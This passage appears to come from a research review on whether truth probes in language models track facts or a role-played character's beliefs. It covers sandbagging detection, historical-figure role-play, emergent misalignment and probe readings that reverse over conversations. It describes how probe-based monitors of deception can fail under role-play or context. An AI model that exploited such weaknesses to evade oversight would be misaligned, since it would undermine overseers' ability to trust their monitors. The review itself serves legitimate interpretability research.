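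The fixed sentence doesn't isolate format, because it also removes the reasoning that helped to identify the answer as sandbagging. A simpler confounder, the subject of the questions, may be more important. The question set alone predicts the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946, because most of the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous knowledge and most of the honest ones are to general exam questions. A probe could therefore rank the answers by subject, in either direction, without detecting deception. The pattern in the table also appeared within each question set, but one set had only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones.

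## Whether truth probes change when a model adopts a character

The stress test on role-played answers scored every probe against the facts, regardless of what the character believed. A probe may fail this test because it is a poor probe, or because the model has come to represent the character's claims as true and the probe correctly detects this. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether a model's representation of truth changes when it adopts a character.

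### Two accounts of a role-playing model

When a language model plays a character, it may keep the same representation of what is true and change only what it says. If so, a truth probe should rank statements the same way whichever character the model plays. Alternatively, the model may represent as true whatever the character believes. In that case, the probe should score the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth as true when the model plays Aristotle.

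Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish the simulator, which is the language model plus the procedure that samples text from it, from the characters it can play. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs, but it can play characters that do. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions, they describe it as playing a helpful, truthful person who knows what people knew in 2018.

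They also hold that a language model has no authentic voice of its own. On this view, the ordinary assistant is one more character, and the model's default beliefs are that character's beliefs. A probe can't settle whether they are right, because they take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters.

In a debate described in the forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that Claude realises the assistant instead of role-playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replies by asking what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If the same process produces both Kennedy and the assistant, it is harder to treat the assistant's beliefs as the model's own.

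Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model could learn to infer from the prompt which kind of source is writing, and answer accordingly. This could work because some sources of text on the internet are truthful on many topics, and their texts may share features such as a formal style. In line with this, fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge.

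To study the mechanism, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Truthful agents mostly used the true meaning and untruthful agents the false one. Just before the model gave its result, linear probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, depending on the agent. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached only about 46% and 25%. The researchers infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one based on the agent.

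So the true answer can still be present when an untruthful agent is writing, as the first account requires, but there is no evidence that the model marks it as true. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning counted as true, so in their artificial world, truth is only what the truthful agents have in common.

A false belief can also depend on the character. The forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on documents that say Qwen3 believes a certain claim. The model then acted as if it believed the claim, which was false, only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user.

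### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested the two accounts with 15 historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli. A historical figure's period settles much of what they would think is true, which is hard to determine for a fictional villain. For each figure, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of four kinds. These examples are for Darwin.

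| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between falsehoods Darwin would have accepted and falsehoods on similar topics that he would not have accepted. If role-play does not change the model's representation of truth, the scores for both kinds should stay the same or shift together. If the model adopts Darwin's view, the scores for the falsehoods he believed should move towards those of the true statements.

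The probes were logistic regressions trained on the bare statements by Marks and Tegmark, with no character in the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3 8B. They induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt describes the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt give biographical facts without naming the character.
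- Fine-tuning trains the model on in-character answers to 300 general questions.
- Open Character Training, which Maiya and colleagues published in 2025, is a longer training pipeline built to instil a character.

According to a judge model, Llama spoke as the character in all its answers under the system prompt, in 98.4% after fine-tuning, and in only about half when given 32 biographical examples. So if the probe scores barely change under the system prompt, the reason isn't that Llama failed to adopt the character.

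### A large gap between two low scores

Sturgeon and colleagues summarise the comparison as a protection gap:

gap = (change in score of falsehoods the character would accept) − (change in score of falsehoods the character would reject).

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 for the system prompt and +0.93 for fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 characters under both methods. The gap was smaller for biographical examples (+0.46) and character training (+0.56).

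A gap can be large even when no score rises, so this one does not by itself show that the model adopted the characters' beliefs. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods the characters believed by 0.91 and those of falsehoods they rejected by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. Both kinds started at about −1, on the false side of the boundary at 0, and ended near −2 and −3 respectively, so even the falsehoods the characters believed moved further from true.

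Scores also fell by 1.61 for true statements that the character accepted and by 2.38 for neutral true statements. Most of the change is therefore a general shift, as in the two-dimensional toy model, where the role moved every point and the threshold no longer worked.

The size of a gap is also hard to judge in raw probe scores, so Sturgeon and colleagues use a calibrated scale as well. If s is a statement's score, and m_false and m_true are the average scores of known false and true statements, the calibrated score is

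z = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false).

An average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. A lift is a change in z.

On this scale the gaps are small. In Qwen, the system prompt produced a gap of +0.033, or about 3% of the distance from false to true, and only nine of the 15 characters had a positive gap. In Llama, the gap of +0.56 for character training corresponds to about +0.04 with the original probe. At the same rate, the gap of +0.86 for prompting would be about +0.06.

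The +0.93 gap may not be due to fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned model also received the character's system prompt, which produced almost as large a gap without any fine-tuning.

In Llama, part of the effect doesn't depend on the character. With 32 examples from the character's own biography, the gap at layer 30 was +0.88. It was still +0.67 when the facts came from other characters' biographies, and about +0.35 with neutral facts from Wikipedia. Any biography seems to produce some positive gap in Llama. In Qwen, only the matching biography did.

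The size of the gap also depends on the layer, so its sign is more informative. A data card for an earlier version of *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives a gap of +2.56 for biographical examples at layer 20 of Qwen, while the later version reports +1.18 at layer 24.

The model does represent what the character would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. A near-zero cosine proves little by itself, but the truth probe also gave the two kinds of falsehood nearly equal scores before the model adopted a character. This is good evidence that a probe for truth can differ from a probe for a character's beliefs.

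### Emergent misalignment

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues measured models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data in one narrow domain can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated ones, as Betley and colleagues showed in 2025. The main comparison models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They have no historical character whose beliefs the researchers could look up, so the researchers used 13 sets of true and false statements, on subjects from atrocities and conspiracy theories to capital cities. A language model wrote twelve of the sets, each with 200 matched pairs, and the thirteenth came from an existing dataset of unrelated factual claims.

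| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Calibrated lift |
|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 |
| Character training | +0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 |

The figure of 0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average increase for two sets of statements, denial of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for those responsible (+0.27). The increase was 0.16 for conspiracy theories and 0.01 for plain factual errors. Surprisingly, bad medical advice changed how a model represents the Holocaust. But a false statement that rises from 0 to 0.28 is still closer to the average false statement than to the average true one.

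Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its worldview. The lifts support a difference in degree, but they aren't fully comparable. The figure for character training comes from layer 30 and subtracts the change in rejected falsehoods. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, it is +0.201. The measurements also use different kinds of statements, such as a claim about the aether and praise for a dictator.

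The amount of training is an unlikely explanation. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Llama to speak as Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples (7,049) as for a misaligned model. The lift was +0.17 for Lovelace and +0.44 for the misaligned model. The control used ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover the more elaborate character training.

The changes in the misaligned models also don't match a general villain's worldview. Probe scores for false statements in favour of AI dominating humans rose by 0.12 in Llama but only 0.03 in Qwen 2.5 14B, and fell by 0.10 in Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and a misaligned model presumably assigns a higher likelihood to hateful claims.

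*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. Misaligned models in its experiments seemed to recover after only a few examples of good behaviour, but this depended largely on the length of the training responses. However, the pattern that Sturgeon and colleagues found did appear again after training on insecure code, with a lift of +0.23 for historical denial in Qwen 2.5 14B.

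### Whether the model stands by its claim

A model that believes a claim should defend it and use it in later reasoning. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore continued the conversation after the model made a claim. In one test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asked a question whose answer should depend on whether the claim is true.

Llama fine-tuned on a historical character defended the character's false beliefs in 14.2% of cases, true statements the character would accept in 64.9%, and falsehoods the character would reject in 0.5%. After character training, it defended the character's false beliefs in 62% of cases. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of its false claims but only 35% of true ones, so it wasn't just refusing to back down on every claim.

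When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character but withdrew the claim, saying he was not a physicist. Sturgeon and colleagues see such retractions as a sign of weak commitment to the character's beliefs. But in the description used to produce his training answers, Darwin is modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. The model may therefore have retracted the claim to stay in character, and with a more dogmatic character it might have kept the claim without believing it any more deeply.

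For fine-tuned characters, the probe score weakly predicts whether the model defends a statement. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, so the score explains only about 4% of the variation.

The misaligned models don't show this agreement. Within a subject, a statement's lift didn't predict whether the model defended it (correlation −0.05). These models also defended false claims about harmless subjects at high rates, even though the probe scores for those subjects had hardly changed. The behavioural tests show that emergent misalignment makes a model persist in defending false claims, but they don't confirm that the probe has found the beliefs behind this behaviour.

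### Misaligned models that still represent the truth

A model can also become misaligned while its truth probe still favours the facts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on one false fact at a time, using 12 facts from the news. They created two false datasets for each fact. The *instructed* version came from a prompt to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The *immersive* version described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these prompts before training.

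They measured the surviving belief in the true fact as

(average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. All the models trained on the instructed version asserted the false fact, but those with more surviving belief in the true one were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. On 11 of the 12 facts, the immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed one.

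This seems to conflict with the finding that misaligned models represent falsehoods as more true, but the two studies tested different statements. One used statements about the fact used in training, and the other used statements about atrocities that the training data never mentioned. A model might keep representing the original fact correctly but learn to output statements it represents as false, and its representations of other subjects might shift as a result.

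The probe evidence in *Knowingly Wrong* is also mixed. In a separate experiment, the model learned increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the answers got worse, misalignment rose, from 4% to over 60% in mathematics, and the truth probe became less able to separate the true answers from the trained ones. By that measure, the model's belief in the true answers weakened, though its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the inconsistency among these measures, but the two experiments don't support a simple rule that a higher truth score for the facts goes with more misalignment.

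### Statements in the user's turn

A more basic objection to the historical experiment is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the probed statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading someone else's claim while it played Darwin. A model may represent a user's remark about the aether as false and still process the same sentence differently when speaking as Darwin. The experiment therefore can't by itself show what the model represents while it is speaking in character.

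The behavioural tests are a partial check because they place a statement in the assistant's turn and then challenge it. The probe's score helped predict which statements the model would defend, so it has some connection with the model's own claims, but the connection is weak (a correlation of 0.21). The model would also not necessarily have generated these statements itself, and a role that builds up over a long conversation may have a different effect from one in a system prompt.

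Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether a probe trained on bare text still works in the chat format. On held-out true and false statements, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen, but it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. This makes the results above from layer 30 less secure than those from layer 56. They include the score changes under the system prompt, the biographical controls and the correlation between probe scores and behaviour.

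### Retrained and fixed probes

After fine-tuning, an experimenter can keep the original probe or train a new one. A new probe can detect truth even if the model now represents it along a different direction, but it may instead detect another property that also separates the true training statements from the false ones.

For persona fine-tuning, the choice between the original and retrained directions makes little difference. At layer 30 of Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. At layer 56, the average similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for character training. Character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did but produced a smaller lift, so how far a direction turns is a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

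The lift from emergent misalignment also appears when the probe is kept fixed. For denial of historical atrocities in Llama, the lift was +0.29 with the retrained probe and +0.48 with the original probe and scale. Both Qwen models showed the same pattern, so retraining the probe can't have created the lift.

Character training gives a less stable answer. These are the protection gaps at layer 56 of Llama.

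| Probe direction | True and false averages for the scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained model | +0.201 |
| Original | Original model | +0.04 |
| Original | Trained model | +0.39 |

The gap differs nearly tenfold between the last two rows, although the direction is the same. The likely reason is the denominator of the calibrated score. If training brings true and false statements closer together along the original direction, the same movement covers a larger share of the distance between them. All three values are positive, which supports some shift towards the character's beliefs, but the size of the shift depends on the measure.

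Sturgeon and colleagues also removed the direction that separates accepted from rejected falsehoods, in case the retrained probe had picked it up. In Llama, 61% of the gap remained. The character's rejection of modern truths is harder to confirm with probes. With a retrained probe, modern truths that the character would reject scored lower relative to truths it would accept, but the original probe didn't show this. The models did deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training.

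*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that retraining probes can give very misleading results even when the model stays the same. A system prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret value of 0 or 1 and tells it to deceive rivals but tell allies the truth. The experiment trained truth probes on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 wordings of the system prompt. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

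The retrained probes alone would make it look as if a change of wording had reversed the model's representation of truth. But fixed probes can also fail. In Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on prompts that stated the value fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, while probes retrained on that task reached 1.000.

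## How probe readings change during a conversation

A system prompt gives a model its role at the start, but a model can also take on a role gradually, as its own earlier answers become part of the text it reads. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They found that a probe's ranking of true and false answers can reverse within a few exchanges, but only for questions on the topic of the conversation. The historical characters had moved probe scores only slightly, so the two results need reconciling.

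### Yes/no questions and the margin score

A language model wrote the yes/no questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true, which makes "Yes" and "No" correct about equally often. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions are generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space or whether the model is a large language model. Others are about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

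Each question appears at the end of the context as a user message, once with the reply "Yes" and once with the reply "No". Lampinen and colleagues take the activation at the reply word, so they can score both answers regardless of which one Gemma would have given. Because the questions are balanced, the probe has to use something the model has computed about whether the answer fits the question.

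The probe is a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions. To measure how well it separates correct from incorrect answers, the researchers add up the differences between their scores:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its correct and incorrect answers. Here is an invented example with two questions, one about sound in space (correct answer "No") and one about whether the Sun is larger than the Earth ("Yes").

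| Question and context | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, empty prompt | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Sun, empty prompt | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sound, after a conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Sun, after a conversation | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin falls from 9 to −6, so the probe now scores the incorrect answers higher overall. If the conversation had added 10 to every score, the margin would have stayed at 9, because a shift common to both answers cancels. A bonus for the word "Yes" would also cancel, since it would raise the score of the correct answer to one question and the incorrect answer to the other. The general shifts that complicated the results for historical characters therefore don't affect the margin. But the margin is a sum, so a few large differences can hide smaller reversals, as when differences of 10 and −1 add up to 9.

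### Opposite day

The first experiment uses a prompt of three exchanges. In the first exchange, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prewritten reply follows this instruction by stating that today is not opposite day. The other two exchanges are example questions, answered with the false claims that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

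Before the prompt, the probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to held-out questions. The separation shrank substantially after the first exchange and reversed over the next two. It also reversed for a probe trained on yes/no questions about ethics. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise, perhaps because it answered fewer of the questions correctly to begin with.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this first probe had learned which behaviour the model treats as correct. Assistants are trained to give factual answers, so the correct behaviour is normally to answer factually, but on opposite day it is to answer falsely. This is the same compliance confounder as in the tests on role-played answers.

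They therefore retrained the probe, adding an opposite-day version of each generic training question and labelling the answers by the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues later similarly added forced wrong answers to their training data. The retrained probe used a single direction that separated correct from incorrect answers both with and without the opposite-day prompt. This shows that the activations still contained the facts on opposite day, even though the first probe's readings had reversed. The main results on longer conversations come from the retrained probe.

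### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One of the two longer conversations, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, a role-play, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the researchers replaced the original model's name with "Gemma" and replayed the text as though Gemma had written the replies.

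In both cases the margin for questions on the topic became negative by the end, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
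| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered general science questions correctly. The probe's readings matched this pattern, reversing on the chakra questions but not on the general science ones. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether the probe measures what Gemma represents as true or which answer it would now give.

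The stability on generic questions partly results from how the layer was chosen. Lampinen and colleagues tested the probe at each layer on held-out generic questions in the empty prompt, in the opposite-day prompt and in the conversation they were about to study. They were therefore less likely to choose a layer where the probe failed on generic facts after the conversation. Their layer-by-layer analysis reduces this concern, because the reversal appears about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe can detect factuality reliably, and persists in the later layers.

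The original probe, trained only on the empty prompt, gave results similar to the retrained probe's on both conversations. So a probe can be robust to opposite-day prompts without being robust to a role-play about chakras.

### Replays, arguments and stories

Replaying someone else's conversation could have caused the reversal, for instance if Gemma processed the unfamiliar replies as a text to imitate. The researchers therefore repeated the consciousness conversation on-policy, with Gemma writing its own replies. They changed the user's messages only as much as Gemma's replies required. This conversation produced a similar reversal.

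In the next experiment, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few exchanges, the margin swings back and forth depending on which side the model is speaking for. Evidence accumulating in the context can't easily explain this, since all the earlier arguments are still there when the margin swings back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from playing a role rather than from a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

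A change of role can also undo part of a reversal. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it was under evaluation and asking it to review its answers. In the prewritten reply, the model criticises its own misleading claims. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers but remained negative. The margin for generic questions fell, which the researchers hadn't expected, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Perhaps the self-criticism also lowered the model's confidence in its other answers.

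Fiction had a much weaker effect. A user asked for a story, the model's turn contained one, and the questions followed. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that had the same name as the model under study and became conscious, but still much less than after the conversation on the same theme.

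The difference between the stories and the conversations is decent evidence that false claims in the context aren't enough on their own to change probe readings. It doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional label, though, because the model writes about other beings in the stories but makes the claims in its own voice, over several exchanges, in the conversations. A better comparison would keep the conversation about chakras word for word and have the user introduce it as a scene from a play.

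### Smaller models, other probes and steering

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also reversed, though somewhat less strongly, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smaller model may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, which is about chance, so it could not be used to test whether longer conversations reverse the answers.

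Contrast-consistent search, the unsupervised method that compares "Yes" and "No" versions of a text, was less stable than logistic regression. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in a held-out prompt. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic questions. On questions about the conversation's topic, they generally performed near or below chance.

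The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicts whether the correct reply is "Yes". Adding it in an empty prompt made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its original effect, so steering that works in one long context may not work in another. This direction comes from a different token than the main probe's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions whose readings reversed influence what Gemma says.

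### How a premise shifts a probe

A conversation changes many things at once, whereas *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied a much smaller change, placing one or more premises before a statement. For example, the premise might be that December falls in winter in New York, and the statement might be that the days there are shortest in December. The text labels each premise "correct" or "incorrect" and labels the statement in a similar way, and the probe reads the full stop after the statement's label. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and OLMo 7B, with and without instruction tuning.

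The table gives the average probability of truth from logistic regression probes at layer 14 of the smaller Llama, on school science questions. One probe was trained only on statements without premises, and the other was trained on statements after affirmed premises.

| Premise | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the statement, affirmed | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Supports the statement, denied | 0.61 | 0.60 |
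| Contradicts the statement, denied | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Contradicts the statement, affirmed | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Schouten and colleagues compare these numbers with three kinds of belief a probe might measure. A *prior belief* ignores the premise, so the probability should stay the same whatever comes before the statement. A *conditional belief* accepts what the text says about the premise, so the probability should rise when the text affirms a supporting premise and fall when the text denies it. A *marginal belief* depends on how likely the premise is according to the model itself, so the probability should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

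None of the three possibilities fits the results well. Both probes respond to the premise, including the one trained without premises, and no tested layer had a probe that was accurate on statements but insensitive to premises. The response also depends on whether the text affirms or denies the premise, which rules out a purely marginal belief. But denying a premise doesn't reliably move the probability in the opposite direction from affirming it, as a conditional belief requires. Instruction tuning made the probe in OLMo's later layers more sensitive to whether a premise is affirmed or denied, which suggests that the tuned model is more inclined to accept what the prompt asserts.

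The irrelevant premises are more troubling. Schouten and colleagues replaced each premise with random letters or with an unrelated sentence and measured the change as a multiple of the relevant premise's effect,

|p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |p(h; q⁺) − p(h)|,

where h is the statement, q̃ the irrelevant premise and q⁺ the affirmed relevant one. For the probe trained without premises, this averaged 0.89 for random letters and 0.85 for unrelated sentences. For the probe trained with premises, it was 0.43 and 0.56. An average of ratios can exaggerate the problem, because a question on which the relevant premise had almost no effect gives a very large ratio. The researchers use trimmed means, which should help, but nonsense clearly moves these probes too much.

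The directions still seem to affect how the model uses a premise. In the larger Llama, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 without changing the text. The probability of supported statements fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted statements rose. A direction that correlated with truth but that the model didn't use probably wouldn't have this effect.

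*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far context turns the truth vector in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

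The "truth vector" is less closely linked to truth than its name suggests. Adarsh and colleagues tell the model to support or refute a statement and record the activation just before it replies. The vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. Adding context doesn't change the statement's label, so switching the label would reverse the vectors with and without context, leaving the angle between them the same. The angle therefore shows how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, which might explain some of the extra turning.

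Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way training could produce context dependence in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer model on text where true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling the two apart helps such a model predict what comes next, and a linear truth direction emerged. A direction learned for this purpose could easily respond to the surrounding statements. But a single estimate of how truthful the text is can't explain the chakras result on its own, because it should have affected the general facts too.

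### Reasonable updates and errors

Whether a shift in a probe's reading is an error depends on the context and the probe's purpose. If the text describes an invented country where December is a summer month, a reader who accepts the premise should change their view of how long December days are there. The probe's reading should also shift if the probe is meant to track the model's inferences from its context, but not if it is meant to check the model's claims against the real world. Random letters in the context don't justify a shift for either purpose.

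In an opposite-day conversation, once both speakers have agreed on the code, answering "No" tells the user "Yes". A probe's readings should therefore reverse if it tracks what the answer communicates, but not if it tracks the literal answer. The first probe of Lampinen and colleagues may have correctly tracked what the answer communicated, although it no longer measured literal truth.

The consciousness questions have a different problem because nobody can be certain of the correct answers. When a reading reverses, the probe favours a different position, but whether that position is mistaken is debatable. This is one reason for including the chakras conversation, where the answers should be less ambiguous. That conversation gives Gemma a series of claims about chakras but no evidence, so a reading that shifts with it is an error for anyone who wants to know the facts.

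Even then, Gemma may treat a question asked after a long role-play as part of the role-play, taking "Do chakras exist?" as a request for the god's opinion. Lampinen and colleagues recognise that the question could also change the role the model plays. A question that explicitly steps outside the conversation could reduce this ambiguity, but the self-critique experiment suggests that it would also change the reading.

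The alternating argument is the clearest case of probe readings changing for a reason other than updating beliefs. A reasonable listener might shift back and forth as each side makes a good point, but shouldn't return to full agreement with whoever is speaking.

### Why the historical characters caused smaller shifts

In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the Darwin prompt produced no such reversal. Even after they fine-tuned Llama on the characters, falsehoods the characters would have believed averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale from false (0) to true (1), while true statements they would have accepted averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' average by only 0.05.

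The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design.

| Difference | Conversations | Historical characters | Whether anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The answer "Yes" or "No" | The last token of a statement | Not on the same data |
| Speaker | The assistant | The user | Yes, for the characters |
| Probe's training data | Answers to generic questions | Bare statements | Only with and without opposite day |
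| Topic | Questions about the conversation or about general facts | Claims the character would accept or reject | Yes, within each study |
| Length of context | Several exchanges | A system prompt or up to 32 examples | Not separately from content |

Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the statements in the assistant's turn and found no significant change in their results. This greatly weakens the objection that they had measured only how the model processes other people's claims. The speaker alone probably doesn't explain the difference, at least for whole statements.

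Length alone doesn't explain the changes either. Three short exchanges were enough to reverse the first probe on opposite day, while a long story had little effect. In the argument, the margin kept changing direction even though the context only grew longer. Length may still matter in combination with content, for example because each new false answer strengthens the role. A test of this would hold the topic and claims constant and vary the number of exchanges that express them.

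Topic clearly matters in both studies, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect in either. Darwin's views on the aether are as relevant to his character as chakras are to the self-proclaimed god.

The choice of token to probe is the more promising explanation. At the word "Yes", the model has just committed the assistant to an answer, and the activation may show whether that commitment fits the role. At the end of a statement, the reading may depend more on the claim itself. Changing the token made a large difference in von Klinski and colleagues' tests, although there the later token made the probe more robust to a character. Nobody seems to have probed the chakras conversation at the end of full statements, or asked the prompted Darwin yes/no questions and probed the activation at the answer.

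Alternatively, the assistant's earlier false claims may cause most of the change. By the time Gemma gets a question about chakras, its own turns already contain several claims about them. Darwin's system prompt and the biographical examples don't make the model assert anything about the aether first. A simple test would be to let Darwin discuss the aether for a few exchanges before scoring the statements. The difference in models is also worth checking, but size is an unlikely cause. Within the Gemma family, readings changed more in the larger models, and the Llama model whose readings changed so little has 70 billion parameters.

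### Whether the representation moved

A reversal in the probe's readings could mean either that the model's representation of what is true about chakras has changed, or that the probe was always measuring something else, which stopped matching truth during the conversation.

The first evidence for a real change comes from the generic questions. The probe still classifies general facts correctly on the same kind of token after the same conversation, so the conversation hasn't simply broken it. The probe was also trained on opposite-day answers, where following the prompt conflicts with telling the truth, so compliance alone is a poor explanation. The reversal holds across many layers and appears with on-policy replies. The intervention by Schouten and colleagues indicates that truth directions help carry information from a premise to later statements. If the model uses such a direction to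 work out what follows from its context, a context full of claims about chakras should change where answers about chakras fall along that direction.

On the other interpretation, the probe tracks what the current speaker would sincerely say is true. This matches the facts in an empty prompt. It also matches them on opposite day, if the speaker knows the real answer and is only playing a game, so the retraining would not have changed such a probe. After the chakras conversation, the speaker still accepts ordinary science but believes in chakras, which fits the split between topics that Lampinen and colleagues found. The probe should also swing back and forth in an argument, react weakly to a story whose author doesn't believe it, and recover when the speaker becomes a critic, and it did all three. This interpretation therefore explains all the experiments without any change in how the model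 represents the facts.

This second reading seems somewhat better supported, mostly because of the argument experiment. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues points the same way, since it still worked well on Gemma 3 27B when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. In that setting at least, the same model kept a distinction between the facts and the character's claims that a probe could read. However, the test used a system prompt, which is milder than a long role-play, and the answers were full sentences.

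A useful experiment would be to train a new probe on several conversations of this kind, with the answers labeled by the facts, and test it on a conversation about a new topic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests this could work, since a probe trained on all of its datasets together succeeded even where probes trained on ordinary statements had failed. If the new probe worked, the facts about chakras would still be readable, and the old probe would have been following something else. If no new probe worked, the model might have lost the distinction between true and false in that context, or the distinction might no longer lie along a line.

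Running the conversations on a base model would also help, because Lampinen and colleagues attribute the confusion between truth and correct behaviour to assistant training. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements ranked sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version. If a role-play reversed the chat model's readings but didn't change the base model's, that would suggest that assistant training had tied the probe's direction to the answers an assistant is supposed to give.

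## Experiments that vary the wording systematically

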